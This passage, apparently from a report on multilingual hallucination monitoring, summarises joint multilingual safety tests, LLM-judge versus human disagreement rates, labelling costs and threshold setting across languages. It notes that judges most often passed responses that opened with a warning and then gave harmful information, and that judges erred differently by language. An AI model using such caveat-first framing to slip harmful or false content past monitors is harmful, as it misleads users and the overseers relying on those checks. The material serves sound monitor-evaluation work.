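Developers' statements about which languages their models support are often too vague to use in this procedure. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists what the developers of four models said. Two called their models multilingual without naming any languages. The third named only three of the nine tested languages: English, French and Hindi. The fourth said its model supported only English. Anthropic publishes test scores by language for some models, but accuracy on a test doesn't show where to set a monitor's threshold.

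Operators may also not notice when a model changes. When Yao and colleagues tested gpt-6-luna, the interface was a public beta and the model's name included no version, whereas the Microsoft and Perplexity models had dates in their names. If the developer updates an unversioned model, its scores may shift while its name stays the same. Operators can detect such shifts by running a fixed set of questions in each language every week and comparing the scores.

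National AI institutes have jointly tested models in several languages, mainly for safety rather than factual errors. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and gave them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. An LLM judge and human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable.

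The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages:

| Japanese | Telugu | Mandarin | Farsi | French | Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Disagreement was highest in Japanese, a high-resource language, but no more than 5% in Swahili, so a language's resource level wouldn't have predicted where the judge needed checking. The comparison isn't exact, because some languages had only part of the test and most had few annotators. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A hallucination judge could similarly accept an answer that opens with a caveat that it may be wrong and then states something false.

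The annotators noticed more hallucinations and meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, a model invented a film career for him, then switched to English and said that the actress Reese Witherspoon lived in Reykjavik. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for responses like these. Annotators also sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw a prompt again. The institutes recommend several labels per response and independent checks by other annotators.

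Seah and colleagues report on a later test, in nine languages, of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The institutes used two LLM judges and kept their verdicts separate from the annotators' main worksheet. One judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a judge given the same instructions can miss errors in one language and raise false alarms in another.

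In every language, annotators found at least 89% of the agents' outputs free of hallucinations. One of the two agents nearly always replied in the language of the task, but the other replied in Telugu to only about half of the Telugu tasks. Each language had 156 tasks, so a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks. Mistakes in translating the tools' code also caused some of the failures. The tests are therefore more useful as a model for organising native-speaker review than for ranking languages.

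### Hundreds of languages

This procedure may be too expensive for a service that offers 200 languages, though the cost of labelling alone needn't rule it out. At the rate ul Islam and colleagues paid, about $1.80 per passage, a rough test on 250 answers costs $450 per language, or $90,000 for all 200. But they were paying for work in high-resource languages and still struggled to recruit annotators. In many of the 200 languages, the obstacle will be finding people who can do the work.

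Languages can share most of the system. One detector can serve every language, as ul Islam and colleagues showed with 30 languages, so many languages will need only their own threshold and test data. Related languages may also be able to share settings. Zhou and colleagues found that the layers with the best-calibrated confidence overlapped within groups such as the Western European languages. On mathematics questions, a program that chose the layer from the confidence pattern alone did as well as one that was given the language. A team could therefore use a related language's threshold until it has labels, though no study here tests how well that works for hallucinations.

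Translating requests into English can also replace some of this per-language work. At the shared threshold of 0.9, translation cut the average gap Yao and colleagues found from 9–12 points to about 1. But English still did better when they set each language's threshold for a 5% error rate. Grimbly found that translating the African questions into English closed only about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty.

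Thresholds for some languages will remain uncertain even with a fair amount of labelling. Yao and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether a language's threshold would keep errors below the target. They could confirm this in more than half of the cases for only two of the three models, and only with 300 or more labels per language. An operator who needs a guarantee would have to collect more labels or hold back more answers.

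With a limited budget, the team has to decide which languages to check first. In the example with 95% English traffic, 3,800 wrong answers reach English speakers and 700 reach speakers of the smaller language, so improving the English monitor could prevent the most errors. But answers in the smaller language are six times as likely to be wrong. If the team goes only by the number of errors, it may never get to the smaller languages. It should therefore also set a maximum error rate that applies in every language. If it can't show that a language meets that limit, it can restrict the service in that language until it finds someone to check the answers.
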